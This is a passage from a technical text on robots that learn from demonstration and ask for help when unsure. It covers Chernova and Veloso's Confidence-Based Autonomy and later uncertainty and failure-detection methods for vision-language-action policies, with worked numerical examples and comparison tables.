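If the teacher answers "right arm", the robot gains an eleventh demonstration and the average nearest-neighbour distance rises to 5.6 centimetres. This raises the threshold to 16.9 centimetres, so the next cup can stand anywhere from 50 to almost 87 centimetres and still pass the distance test. One distant example has loosened the test across the whole table, including beyond the last demonstrated cup.

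Chernova and Veloso use ring-shaped data to explain why a separate distance test is needed. Suppose the teacher has demonstrated the same action with forty cups, evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 20 centimetres around a hotplate. A simple classifier might represent these positions with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped curve that peaks at their average, the centre of the circle. The classifier is then most confident about a cup standing on the hotplate, even though nobody has demonstrated anything there. Neighbouring cups on the circle are 3.1 centimetres apart, which gives a distance threshold of 9.4 centimetres. The centre is 20 centimetres from every demonstrated cup, which is above the threshold, so the robot asks for help.

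The distance test works here only because the ring is dense. If the same circle had only eight cups, neighbours would be 15.3 centimetres apart and the threshold would be 46 centimetres, so a cup on the hotplate would pass the test. Sparse demonstrations loosen the test, even though a robot with few demonstrations has the most reason to ask.

The test also depends on which features describe the state. Chernova and Veloso use ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance, so a feature with a wide range affects the result more unless somebody rescales it. A feature left out of the state has no effect. If the robot cannot sense whether a cup is full, a full cup at 20 centimetres is at distance zero from the empty one in the demonstration.

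### Ambiguous states and the confidence threshold

An *ambiguous state* is close to demonstrated states, but the demonstrations support more than one action. A cup at 30 centimetres is one centimetre from a cup that the teacher picked up with the right arm and one centimetre from another picked up with the left. It passes the distance test easily, but the classifier has little basis for choosing an arm. The robot may therefore ask about a situation almost identical to one it has observed, and an onlooker may think it has learned nothing.

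Overlaps like this can arise because teachers are inconsistent, sensors are noisy, or the teacher sees things that the robot cannot. Grollman (2010), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, describes the last problem from public demonstrations with an Aibo. Users had a screen that displayed only what the robot detected, but many preferred to watch the Aibo itself. Their commands depended on information missing from the robot's state, so the data seemed contradictory and the Aibo often made apparently random movements.

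To set the confidence threshold, the algorithm holds back some of the demonstrations, trains the classifier on the rest and tests it on those held back. It then averages the confidence of the test cases that the classifier got wrong. It does this separately for each decision boundary, meaning each border that the classifier has drawn around a group of states with the same action:

τᵢ = (sum of confidences in Mᵢ) / |Mᵢ|,

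where Mᵢ is the set of test cases that the classifier wrongly placed inside boundary i, and |Mᵢ| is their number.

Suppose the teacher has given many more demonstrations with cups near the middle of the table. In testing, the classifier wrongly chose the right arm three times, with confidences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.71, so the threshold for the right arm is their average, 0.62. It wrongly chose the left arm twice, at 0.52 and 0.58, so the threshold for the left arm is 0.55. Now a cup appears at 32 centimetres and the classifier chooses the right arm with a confidence of 0.58, which is below the threshold, so the robot asks for help. For a cup at 28 centimetres, it chooses the left arm with the same confidence, and the robot acts because 0.58 is above the left arm's threshold.

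Earlier systems used a single hand-picked threshold. Chernova and Veloso show two ways this can fail. In one set of points, the classifier could separate two actions perfectly, but a fixed threshold marked 28% of the points as uncertain, so the robot would have asked about points it already classified correctly. In another set, the actions overlapped, and the fixed threshold was too low to catch the overlap. Separate thresholds let the robot act freely in the first case and made it ask in the overlapping region in the second.

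When the threshold is the mean confidence of the classifier's mistakes, some mistakes must lie above it unless they all have the same confidence, and the robot would repeat these without asking. In the cup example, one of the three mistakes with the right arm had a confidence of 0.71, well above the threshold of 0.62. Chernova and Veloso chose the mean so that a few noisy points would not determine the threshold, and they suggest the maximum for anyone who wants a more cautious robot. If the classifier makes no mistakes in testing, the threshold drops to zero and only the distance test can prompt a request. That is sensible after a thousand test cases, but after only ten, the lack of mistakes is mostly luck.

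The confidence score need not be a probability either. Chernova and Veloso applied the procedure to one dataset with four kinds of classifier. All four classified between 98.5% and 99.1% of the points correctly and left about 1% for the teacher, but one had thresholds of 335.33 and −68.77, and another had thresholds of 0.825 and −0.268. The scores rank each classifier's own decisions by certainty, and the threshold only has to divide that ranking at a useful point. Unlike some later methods for setting thresholds, this procedure does not guarantee any particular error rate.

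A new demonstration may also help less in an ambiguous state than in an unfamiliar one. One demonstration at 70 centimetres makes the surrounding stretch of table familiar, but another at 30 centimetres may not resolve the ambiguity, because the robot already has examples of both arms there. Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2012) made a similar distinction for mobile robots in *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation*. Their system requests demonstrations of what is "either novel or uncertain", and they report that it generalised better and took up less of the expert's time.

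### The driving experiment

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of collecting demonstrations on a simulated motorway. The robot was a car with its speed fixed at 60 miles an hour, among others moving at 20 to 40. At each step it could stay in its lane or move one lane left or right, and it could use the shoulders on both sides to overtake. Its state consisted of its own lane and noisy distances to the nearest car in each of the three traffic lanes.

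All five methods started from the same 300 demonstrations, about a minute of ordinary driving by the teacher. In the teacher-selected version, the teacher watched the car and decided what further examples it needed, but could not see its confidence or correct its past actions. Two versions used Confident Execution alone, one with a single threshold and the other with multiple thresholds calculated as above. A fourth used only corrections, and the full method combined corrections with multiple thresholds.

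The researchers then tested each policy for 1,000 steps on a stretch of road it had not trained on. The collision rate is the share of those steps the car spent touching another vehicle. A car that always drove straight ahead in the middle lane would have a collision rate of 30%.

| Method | Who initiates a demonstration | Demonstrations used | Final collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-selected | Teacher, in anticipation of mistakes | 1,300 | 2.7% |
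| Single threshold | Robot | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Multiple thresholds | Robot | 504 | 1.9% |
| Corrections only | Teacher, after a mistake | 547 | 0% |
| Full method | Robot or teacher | 703 | 0% |

With multiple thresholds, the robot needed half as many demonstrations as with one, and fewer than half as many as the teacher chose to give. Excluding the first 300 demonstrations, it asked for about 200, compared with about 700 with the single threshold. Chernova and Veloso gave the single threshold some advantage by trying several values by hand and reporting the best.

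A robot that has stopped asking for help can still make mistakes. Both versions that used only Confident Execution finished training when the car made no more requests, but both still hit other cars. The rate of 1.9% amounts to about four seconds of contact in 200 seconds of driving. Typically the car changed lanes too close to another vehicle and touched its bumper. These were *confident errors*, wrong actions that a robot takes without asking because its confidence is high. Requests can't prevent them, because the robot asks only when its confidence or distance score is poor, so here the teacher had to spot and correct them.

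The timing of the demonstrations in the full method fits this explanation. Confident Execution supplied 83% of them, mostly in the first few minutes, when much of the road was new to the robot. Corrections made up 73% of the last hundred demonstrations, when the robot rarely asked for help but had not yet learned to avoid a few remaining collisions.

Learning from corrections alone achieved the same final result as the full method with 156 fewer demonstrations. Chernova and Veloso attribute the difference to requests in which the teacher only confirmed what the robot would have done anyway. But the car had to make mistakes before the teacher could correct them, and it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the full method. The full method therefore needed fewer than two extra demonstrations for each collision it avoided. That would be worthwhile for a real vehicle, although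 188 collisions would still be unacceptable on a real road. Learning from corrections alone also needed the teacher's constant attention, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could respond accurately.

Even the full method relied on generalisation for almost all states. The simulator has more than 600,000 possible states when distances are rounded to whole numbers, and 703 demonstrations cover about 0.1% of them.

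The experiment was limited by having only one teacher, who was one of the two authors and so knew how the algorithm worked. The simulator also paused during every request, whereas a car on a motorway cannot stop in its lane and wait for advice. The algorithm assumes that pausing is possible, which is reasonable for an arm above a table but not for anything falling, flying or in traffic.

The demonstration counts are also less comparable than they appear in the table, because the methods had different stopping rules. The teacher-selected run ended when the teacher saw no further improvement, although its policy had already stabilised at about 1,100 demonstrations. Chernova and Veloso also give only one result per method and don't estimate how much it might vary if they repeated the training. During the teacher-selected run, the policy changed a great deal from one test to the next. After 500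 demonstrations, the car mostly kept to the empty left shoulder and had few collisions. After 600, it favoured the centre lane and spent 38.8% of its time in contact with other cars. The difference between 2.7% and 1.9% could be due to chance, though the difference between 1,300 and 504 demonstrations is probably too large for that.

### When two actions are equally good

Confidence-Based Autonomy assumes that each state has one best action and that the teacher always demonstrates it. But if a post stands directly in front of a walking robot, passing on the left is as good as passing on the right, and most people will sometimes go left and sometimes right. Suppose the robot has ten examples of each. Its confidence is about 50%, so it asks. The teacher says "left" this time and "right" the next, so the confidence barely changes. After a hundred more answers, the robot is still at about 50%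 and still asking, although either route was safe from the beginning.

Chernova measured the effect with QRIO, a small humanoid robot from Sony. She recorded 50 walks around a post and presented them to the algorithm in 20 random orders. The robot ended with a complete policy, one confident enough to act in every state, in only 20% of these trials. It used 100 demonstrations on average, 43 of them in the regions where more than one action was acceptable.

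Her remedy adds "option classes" to the classifier. The algorithm collects the demonstrations that fall below the confidence threshold and looks for clusters among them. If a cluster has more than three points and includes at least two different actions, the algorithm gives all its points a new label, such as "left or right". In that region the robot no longer asks for help, but picks one of the actions at random, in proportion to how often the teacher chose each. If it steps left, for example, it leaves the region and then follows the other demonstrations around the left side.

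With option classes, 90% of the trials ended in a complete policy. The average number of demonstrations fell to 67, with 15 in the overlapping regions, so nearly all of the reduction came from the robot asking fewer questions that had no single right answer.

The remedy's weakness is that it assumes every action in an overlapping region is valid. Chernova observes that the robot can't tell whether inconsistent demonstrations come from a free choice, sensor noise or human error. If either arm can safely lift a cup at 30 centimetres, choosing at random is fine. But suppose the teacher used the left arm for full cups because its grip is steadier, and the robot can't sense whether a cup is full. Both actions appear in the data at the same position, and an option class would make the robot use the wrong arm for some of the full cups. Under the original method, the robot would have kept asking,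 which is tedious but avoids spills. With either method, the robot can't find out why the teacher's answers differ, because the teacher can reply only by choosing an action.

### Earlier systems that asked

Learners that ask when unsure predate Confidence-Based Autonomy. *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) introduced a framework called "Ask For Help" for programs that learn from rewards. Such a program estimates how good each action is in each state. According to Chernova and Veloso, it asks other agents for advice when its estimates for all actions are roughly equal. The difficulty is the same as with the post in the QRIO's path, because equal estimates may mean either that the learner has no idea what to do or that the choice does not matter.

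*Acquisition of probabilistic behavior decision model based on the interactive teaching method* (Inamura, Inaba and Inoue, 1999) describes a mobile robot that calculated how sure it was of each decision from a statistical model of its past interactions. The robot used this "sureness" to choose its behaviour and to make suggestions and ask questions of its user. *Incremental Acquisition of Behavior Decision Model* (Inamura, Inaba and Inoue, 2001) reports later experiments in which a robot learned to avoid obstacles from only a few lessons, and its behaviour reflected its teacher's preferences. Chernova notes that this approach could handle only states with discrete values, such as "near" and "far".

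Dogged Learning, which Grollman and Jenkins (2007) used to teach an Aibo to mimic and to seek a ball, is the method most similar to Confidence-Based Autonomy. It produces continuous commands, such as a walking speed, whereas Confidence-Based Autonomy chooses from a list. In the version that Grollman's thesis describes, the human, the learned policy and a default controller each have a confidence level, and the one with the highest level controls the robot. The human's confidence is 100% when giving a command and 0% otherwise. The default controller, which keeps the robot still, has a constant confidence of 10%. The learned policy therefore acts when the human gives no command and its own confidence exceeds 10%. If its confidence is lower, the robot stops and requests a demonstration. Lights on the Aibo's back show its confidence, so the teacher can also offer help before the robot asks.

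The fixed cut-off is the main difference from Chernova and Veloso's method, and its value seems to have been chosen by judgement. Chernova gives 0.25 for the 2007 system, and Grollman's thesis uses 10%.

The systems also handle unanswered requests differently. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, an unanswered request adds nothing to the training data. In Dogged Learning, the policy trains on the default controller's commands when the human is absent, and Grollman acknowledges that this biases the policy. A robot that often waits in the same place without an answer could learn to stand still there, and eventually stop asking.

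Singi, He and colleagues (2023) later applied the same idea to a longer horizon. Their robot asks for help when it has low confidence that the whole task will succeed, even if the next action is easy to choose.

### Where the line falls

In all these systems, a robot asks for instruction to get new data and generalises from data it already has. When the two-armed robot meets a cup at 70 centimetres, it has no similar example, so it asks for one. If the next cup stands at 66 centimetres, the robot can generalise from that new example. The thresholds determine in which states the robot asks and in which it generalises, and each new example shifts the boundary between them.

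The engineer can also directly adjust the thresholds at which the robot asks for help. Chernova and Veloso point out that learning from corrections alone is a special case of their method, with the thresholds set so that the robot never asks. At the opposite setting, the robot asks before every action, and the teacher is operating it by remote control. Between these extremes, stricter thresholds take more of the teacher's time but lead to fewer mistakes during training. The number of mistakes avoided for a given amount of the teacher's time depends on how well distance and confidence predict mistakes.

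Most developers freeze a policy once training ends. Chernova and Veloso propose leaving Confident Execution on, so that a robot at work would still stop and notify somebody when a sensor fails or something unexpected appears. They had not tested this use. The extra computation is negligible when the state is four numbers describing traffic. A robot that works from camera images would first need a measure of distance between images that reflects more than how similar they look.

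## How can a robot tell that its next action is unreliable?

The distance and confidence tests in Confidence-Based Autonomy do not transfer directly to a VLA model. The distance test is a poor fit because moving a lamp can change almost every pixel in a camera image of the same cup. The confidence test needs a short list of named actions for a classifier to score, and a VLA model produces a stream of motor commands instead. Researchers have therefore looked for other quantities that they can calculate while the robot works and that rise when an action is likely to be wrong.

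### Missing knowledge and real ambiguity

In an unfamiliar state, a policy is uncertain because it lacks knowledge, which researchers call *epistemic* uncertainty. A policy can also be uncertain because the state is ambiguous, as when half the teachers grasp a cup by the handle and half by the rim. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes this second kind, *aleatoric* uncertainty, to inherent randomness in the data. More demonstrations reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

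Ambiguity is a good reason to ask for help only if the choice matters, as QRIO's repeated questions about the post showed. It makes no difference whether a robot picks up an empty cup by the handle or the rim, but if somebody says "put the cup in the bin" and there are two cups on the table, the robot should find out which one they mean. If the signal that triggers a request doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from harmless ambiguity, the robot will make many pointless requests.

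Most studies compare signals by *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen successful run. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect. Because ROC-AUC measures how well a signal ranks runs, it does not depend on where an engineer sets the alarm threshold.

### Distance from the training data

A neural network turns an image into successive lists of numbers. The later lists, called features or embeddings, reflect what the policy uses to choose an action more than they reflect raw pixels, so distances between them are more informative than distances between images. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) tested a simple way to use these distances. They stored the features from successful and failed runs of a VLA model, then scored each new state by its distance to the successes minus its distance to the failures.

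Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, summarise the features of successful runs by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and compute the Mahalanobis distance

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z stands for the current features. This measures distance in units of normal variation. If one feature usually varies by 10 and another, unrelated feature by 1, a change of 5 counts as half a unit in the first and five units in the second.

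*Random network distillation* scores how unfamiliar a state is without computing explicit distances. It uses two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on data from successful runs. The score is the difference between their outputs, which is small in familiar states and larger in unfamiliar ones. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) apply this method to the policy's own features, so that a change the policy ignores should have little effect on the score.

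All these methods look for missing knowledge, and they can both raise false alarms and miss failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a pure novelty detector raises an alarm in any new situation, including those that the policy can handle. A new tablecloth, for example, may be far from the training data even though the robot can still pick up the cup. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor may miss failures close to demonstrated states. Measuring distance from a mean also brings back the problem of the cups around the hotplate, because the mean of a ring is its empty centre, which is then at distance zero. Lyu and colleagues compared their single mean with a nearest-neighbour version on one set of tasks and kept the mean, so the problem did not seem to matter there.

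### Disagreement among networks and among samples

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn from the same demonstrations but start with different random weights. Near the demonstrations, they agree because they all have to fit the same actions. Farther away, the demonstrations don't constrain their predictions, so disagreement is a sign of missing knowledge. EnsembleDAgger uses this disagreement to decide whether the learner or the teacher should act. Xu and colleagues describe ensembles as the long-standing default for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but one that takes a lot of computation because several networks have to be trained and run. This is a serious problem when each network has billions of parameters. The networks can also agree on a mistake, because they share the same data. If the salad dressing stood in one place in every demonstration, they may all direct the robot to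 that place even if the bottle has moved.

A robot that uses a diffusion policy, or a related model such as π0, can check for disagreement without extra networks. The model's output is partly random, so the robot can sample ten actions for the same image and measure how much they differ. However, a wide spread may only mean that several different actions are good.

Suppose a gripper can take a cup by its left or right side. Five of ten samples aim 4 centimetres to the left of the cup's centre and five aim 4 centimetres to the right. The variance is 16 square centimetres, although every sample is a good grasp. Suppose instead that the ten samples are spaced 1 centimetre apart, from 4.5 centimetres left of the centre to 4.5 centimetres right, so that many would hit the cup instead of gripping it. The variance is then 8.25 square centimetres, so using variance to measure uncertainty would rank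 the harmless case as more uncertain.

Römer and colleagues therefore use *entropy*, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of samples in each bin. Entropy depends on how many bins the samples fill, not on how far apart the bins are. With bins one centimetre wide, the two-sided grasp fills two bins and has an entropy of 1 bit, while the even spread fills ten and has 3.3 bits. Their score repeats this calculation for each dimension of movement and each step of an action chunk, then adds the results. The score works if the valid options form a few distinct groups. But a round cup without a handle can be grasped from any side, so a policy that uses all of these grasps has high entropy even though every one works.

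A narrow spread doesn't guarantee success either, because it shows only that the policy keeps choosing the same action. The arm that closed its gripper on air where the dressing bottle used to stand might well have aimed for the same spot in all ten samples.

In *LM-X*, Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026) train a VLA model to predict its own error instead of measuring the spread of samples. The model outputs a variance along with each movement. During training, a large variance reduces the penalty for a wrong movement but adds its own penalty, so the model does best by predicting high variance only where its errors tend to be large. The researchers note that this variance does not isolate uncertainty caused by missing knowledge and cannot certify that an unfamiliar situation is safe.

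Sampling also takes time. Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten actions instead of one made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower. Comparing successive action chunks takes less computation. These chunks overlap because the robot usually computes a new one before finishing the old one. A sharp difference between the two plans for the same moment can be a sign of trouble, or a sensible reaction to a cup that somebody has just moved.

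### Probabilities of action tokens

Some VLA models, including OpenVLA and π0-FAST, output actions as tokens, much as a language model outputs words. For each token, the model computes a probability for every possible value, which gives a confidence score without extra computation. If the gripper token has a 98% probability of being "close", its entropy is low. If "close" and "open" each have a probability of 50%, the entropy is 1 bit.

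These probabilities cannot by themselves separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A 50–50 split may mean that the model learned from many examples of each action, or that it has hardly any evidence for either. One remedy works with the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and treats them as amounts of evidence α₁ to α_K for the K leading tokens. Missing knowledge is then

K / Σ(αₖ + 1).

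With evidence of 1 for each of two tokens, the formula gives 2/4, or 0.5. With evidence of 100 for each, it gives 2/202, or about 0.01, although the probabilities are 50–50 in both cases. A companion formula for ambiguity rises from 0.50 to 0.69. How well the two formulas separate lack of evidence from ambiguity depends on the raw scores, and a network is not guaranteed to produce low scores in a state that was absent from its training data.

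A more basic problem is that a token's probability concerns the next movement, while the user cares about the task. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of an arm that moves with nothing in its gripper. If the teachers opened and closed the gripper at random during this movement, the policy will be very uncertain about the gripper, but this uncertainty will not affect the task. Conversely, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, note that a policy may still assign high probability to its next action after an irreversible failure. For example, after an arm has knocked the cup off the table, its policy may still assign high probability to a particular movement towards the bin.

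### A network trained to predict failure

The remaining approach learns the warning signal from examples. Gu and colleagues collected runs, labelled each as a success or failure, and trained a network called SAFE to predict failure from the VLA model's internal features. SAFE has only one or two layers and adds less than a millisecond per decision. They plotted the features of π0-FAST and found that failing runs from different tasks entered the same region. In one run, the features stayed outside this "failure zone" until the robot dropped a pot.

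Unlike a distance score, SAFE can learn which unfamiliar states are harmless. But training it requires letting the robot fail many times, and the network may not detect kinds of failure that were missing from the training examples.

Gu and colleagues compared most of these signals, but not ensembles, on OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST in simulation. The figures below are average ROC-AUCs in per cent. "New tasks" are tasks that the detector had no runs from, whether or not the policy had trained on them.

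| Signal | Known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 55.8 | 61.6 |
| Variance of ten sampled actions | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| Change between successive plans | 74.2 | 73.7 |
| Random network distillation | 74.6 | 66.0 |
| Distance to nearest stored features | 81.3 | 73.9 |
| SAFE | 81.4 | 78.0 |

The first and third rows average fewer test settings than the others because not every model outputs tokens or overlapping plans, but token probability is still clearly the weakest signal. SAFE is the best on average, although simple distance to stored examples does as well on known tasks and about four points worse on new ones. In two of the four settings, another signal does slightly better than SAFE on new tasks.

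The ranking of uncertainty measures varies between policies. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring how jerkily the commands change from one step to the next. When Lyu and colleagues tested such measures on one set of tasks, the ROC-AUCs were about 88% for π0 but between 36% and 51% for OpenVLA-OFT. Token probability scored 49% for π0 and 83% for OpenVLA-OFT, while Mahalanobis distance did well on both, at 92% and 86%. The OpenVLA-OFT figures are rough because only 26 of its 600 runs failed.

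### INSIGHT: learning when to ask from token uncertainty

Tokens may still contain useful information despite the poor results for raw token probabilities. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tested whether a small network could find a pattern in them that an average hides. They trained π0-FAST on 17 tasks in a toy kitchen, then recorded it on four: lifting a carrot, lifting an eggplant, putting corn in a pot and putting the pot in the sink. For every token, they computed its entropy, its negative log-probability and the two evidence-based scores for ambiguity and missing knowledge. A small transformer, the type of network behind language models, took the whole sequence for one action chunk and returned the probability that the robot needed help at that step.

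The 160 ordinary runs used four starting arrangements for each task. The 469 shifted runs had objects in new positions and orientations, or objects the robot had never seen. The researchers trained the classifier with two kinds of label. For *step labels*, an annotator marked each step as needing help if the chosen action did not contribute to the task. This is slow and partly a matter of opinion. *Episode labels* record only whether the run succeeded. For these, the researchers assumed that no step of a successful run needed help and that at least one step of a failed run did, without identifying which.

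For comparison, the researchers also set simple entropy thresholds with conformal prediction, which uses past cases to limit a chosen error rate. They aimed to miss at most 20% of the cases in which the robot needed help.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to judge the results, because a robot that never asks is right at every step that needs no help. Suppose 27 of 100 steps need help, and the robot asks at 30 steps, 20 of which are among the 27. Its *precision*, the share of requests that were needed, is 20/30, or 0.67. Its *recall*, the share of needed requests that it made, is 20/27, or 0.74. The *F1 score* combines them as

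F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.70. F1 is low if either part is low, and it gives no credit for steps at which the robot correctly carried on. A robot that never asked would have an accuracy of 0.73 here and an F1 of zero.

The results below are averages over ten rounds of testing, scored against the annotator's step labels. The classifiers in the lower half were trained only on ordinary runs.

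| Runs | Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Classifier, step labels | 0.887 | 0.800 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| Ordinary | Classifier, episode labels | 0.762 | 0.853 | 0.185 | 0.288 |
| Ordinary | Entropy threshold | 0.484 | 0.323 | 0.818 | 0.450 |
| Shifted | Classifier, step labels | 0.686 | 0.728 | 0.427 | 0.532 |
| Shifted | Classifier, episode labels | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.096 | 0.167 |
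| Shifted | Entropy threshold | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.748 | 0.562 |

In ordinary runs, the classifier trained on step labels found 78% of the steps that needed help, and four out of five of its requests were justified. When trained on episode labels, it made few unnecessary requests but missed more than 80% of the steps that needed help. The entropy threshold met its target for missed cases, but only by triggering so many requests that two-thirds were unnecessary.

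The shifted runs, in which the kitchen had changed, are closer to the situations where a robot most needs such a signal. The best classifier's recall fell from 0.784 in the ordinary runs to 0.427 in the shifted ones, where the entropy threshold had the higher F1. The published figures imply that about 27% of ordinary steps and 43% of shifted steps needed help, so a robot that asked at every step would have an F1 of about 0.43 in the ordinary runs and 0.60 in the shifted ones. Neither the classifier nor the threshold had a higher F1 than constant asking in the shifted runs.

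The classifier does better when it only has to predict whether a run will fail. With step labels, it made at least one request in 91% of the failed shifted runs, and three-quarters of the runs with a request did fail. The entropy threshold raised an alarm in every run. In a separate timing analysis, the classifier with step labels made about seven requests per failed run and 0.7 per successful run. With episode labels, it made 1.6 and 0.1 requests respectively, and its first request in a failed run came about two steps later.

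Karli and colleagues also applied the classifiers to 500 simulated runs of a different π0-FAST model on different tasks. The classifier trained on step labels from all the real runs classified 82% of the simulated runs correctly, compared with 94% for one trained in the simulation. Some of the pattern it learned therefore carries over to new tasks and a retrained policy.

### Failure detectors on the same tests

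Xu and colleagues argue against training a failure detector on failures, because no collection of them will include everything that can go wrong. A robot putting a square on a peg, for example, can drop it early, drop it late, tilt it up or down, or never pick it up. Their detector, FAIL-Detect, therefore learns only from successful runs. In its best version, a network learns to convert the features of familiar observations into random noise of a typical size. For an unfamiliar observation, the network's output is unusually large, which raises the detector's score.

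This worked well for policies that perform one task. When Gu and colleagues adapted the same score to VLA models that perform many tasks, its average ROC-AUC was 79.7% on known tasks and 71.0% on new ones, where SAFE reached 78.0%. They attribute the drop to overfitting. A detector that has learned what success looks like in ten tasks may classify an eleventh as a failure because it looks different.

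Lyu and colleagues tested both detectors and their own SentryVLA on π0, with 500 runs for each of four groups of LIBERO tasks. SentryVLA combines the Mahalanobis distance with a second network that predicts how far a proposed action is from what the teacher would have done. The table gives ROC-AUCs as percentages for tasks that the detectors had not seen.

| Task group | π0's success rate | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | SentryVLA |
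|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 56.8 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 97.0 |
| Spatial | 74.0 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 58.1 |
| Goal | 81.8 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 59.9 |
| LIBERO-10 (long tasks) | 43.4 | 68.3 | 47.3 | 74.1 |

Scores vary much more between task groups than between detectors. All three detectors are excellent on the Object tasks but close to chance on the Spatial ones. Their scores on known Spatial tasks were no better, at 54% to 57%, so the novelty of the tasks does not explain the poor results. A detector that scores well on one benchmark may therefore be almost useless on another, even with the same policy and simulator.

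Römer and colleagues try to avoid alarms about harmless novelty by requiring two signals at once. Their detector, FIPER, sums the random-network score and the action entropy separately over a short window, and predicts failure only if both totals exceed their thresholds. A new tablecloth raises only the random-network score, while a choice between two good grasps may raise only the action entropy. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER predicted failures more accurately and earlier than the methods they compared it with. However, it misses failures in which only one total exceeds its threshold.

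FIPER, FAIL-Detect and SAFE set their thresholds on successful runs. This can limit false alarms in new runs that resemble the old ones, but it gives no limit on missed failures.

Tests on real robots are fewer but encouraging. Lyu and colleagues recorded 240 runs of six tasks on a UR5 arm. Half of the runs failed, and the Mahalanobis distance reached a ROC-AUC of 91%. They then sent the arm towards the edge of its workspace. Without the monitor, the arm triggered a protective stop in all 20 trials. With the monitor, the software halted the arm before a protective stop in 16 trials, but not in the other four. These trials tested only one kind of failure, which the researchers chose in advance.

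A reliability score can also improve a robot's actions without the robot asking for help. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, π0 proposed several actions at each step, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted deviation from the teacher. This raised the success rate from 56% to 73%. Picking a proposal at random gave 57%, so the improvement came from the score rather than the extra sampling.

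### From ranking to calibration

A signal with a high ROC-AUC ranks runs well but may still be useless as a probability. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and results. If C is the robot's confidence and Y is 1 when the task succeeds, perfect calibration means that

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every value c, so that the robot succeeds in 80% of the runs for which its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of the mismatch is *expected calibration error*. Suppose a robot has 90% confidence in 50 runs and succeeds in 35 of them, and has 60% confidence in another 50 and succeeds in 30. The gaps are 20 points and zero, so the error is their average, 10 points.

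A robot's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone decide when to intervene. For example, a robot that succeeds in 57% of its runs and always reports 57% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence whether it is about to succeed or fail. The *Brier score* measures both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the average of (C − Y)², where C is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

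Zollo and Zemel measured the calibration of four VLA models on LIBERO in 22 combinations of model and task group, with 500 runs each. They measured a robot's confidence in the whole task as the average probability of the tokens selected before its first movement. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have lower calibration error on tasks where they succeeded more often. The other two models, which have more compressed action tokens, showed no clear pattern.

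Calibration also changed during a run. For OpenVLA it improved sharply until about halfway, when the robot had seen more of the scene, and then levelled off or got worse. This suggests that a robot might do better to check its confidence again once it is in position, before touching anything. In one run, where the task was to put a wine bottle on a rack, confidence dropped while the gripper was still approaching, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. A check before contact could have prevented this, but the same rule would have interrupted another run in which the grasp succeeded.

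Zollo and Zemel reduced calibration error with two simple corrections. They gave the model 20 rewordings of each instruction and averaged its confidence over them, which cut OpenVLA's error by up to about 40%. They also rescaled confidence separately for each dimension of movement, because the error was up to twice as large in some dimensions as in others. This reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases. All these results come from simulated tasks similar to the models' training data, so it is unclear whether the corrections would work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

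Francis-Meretzki and colleagues go further and train a separate network to forecast success from the sequence of token probabilities. The obvious method would label every step with the final outcome, but then a perfect grasp counts as a failure if the arm drops the cup much later. They instead use *temporal-difference learning*, a standard technique for estimating future reward. It minimises

Σ (f(hₜ) − f(hₜ₊₁))² + (f(h_T) − y)²,

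where f(hₜ) is the forecast from everything up to step t, T is the last step and y is the outcome. Each forecast learns from the one that follows it, and only the last learns directly from the outcome. If the cup slips, the forecast falls at that point, and over many runs the fall spreads back to the states that often lead to slips.

The table compares the average token probability with this forecast on tasks the forecaster was not trained on. WidowX and Franka are real robot arms.

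| Model and setting | Brier score, raw | Brier score, forecast | ROC-AUC, raw | ROC-AUC, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.364 | 0.197 | 48.1 | 72.7 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.282 | 0.192 | 48.3 | 73.0 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.532 | 0.107 | 40.3 | 70.2 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.218 | 0.141 | 48.1 | 83.4 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.294 | 0.228 | 48.0 | 57.4 |

In four of the five rows, the raw probabilities have a worse Brier score than a constant answer of 50%, and none of them ranks failures better than chance. The probabilities become useful once a network has learned how they change over time and which of them matter, which agrees with INSIGHT's result. The gain is smallest on the real Franka arm, where a version that reads the model's internal features instead did better, with a ROC-AUC of 68.4%.

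These forecasts transfer poorly to a different robot in different surroundings. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied the forecaster for OpenVLA in LIBERO to the WidowX arm without retraining, its ROC-AUC was 53.7% and its Brier score was 0.413. A developer who changes both the robot and its surroundings will probably need to collect new runs and retrain the forecaster.

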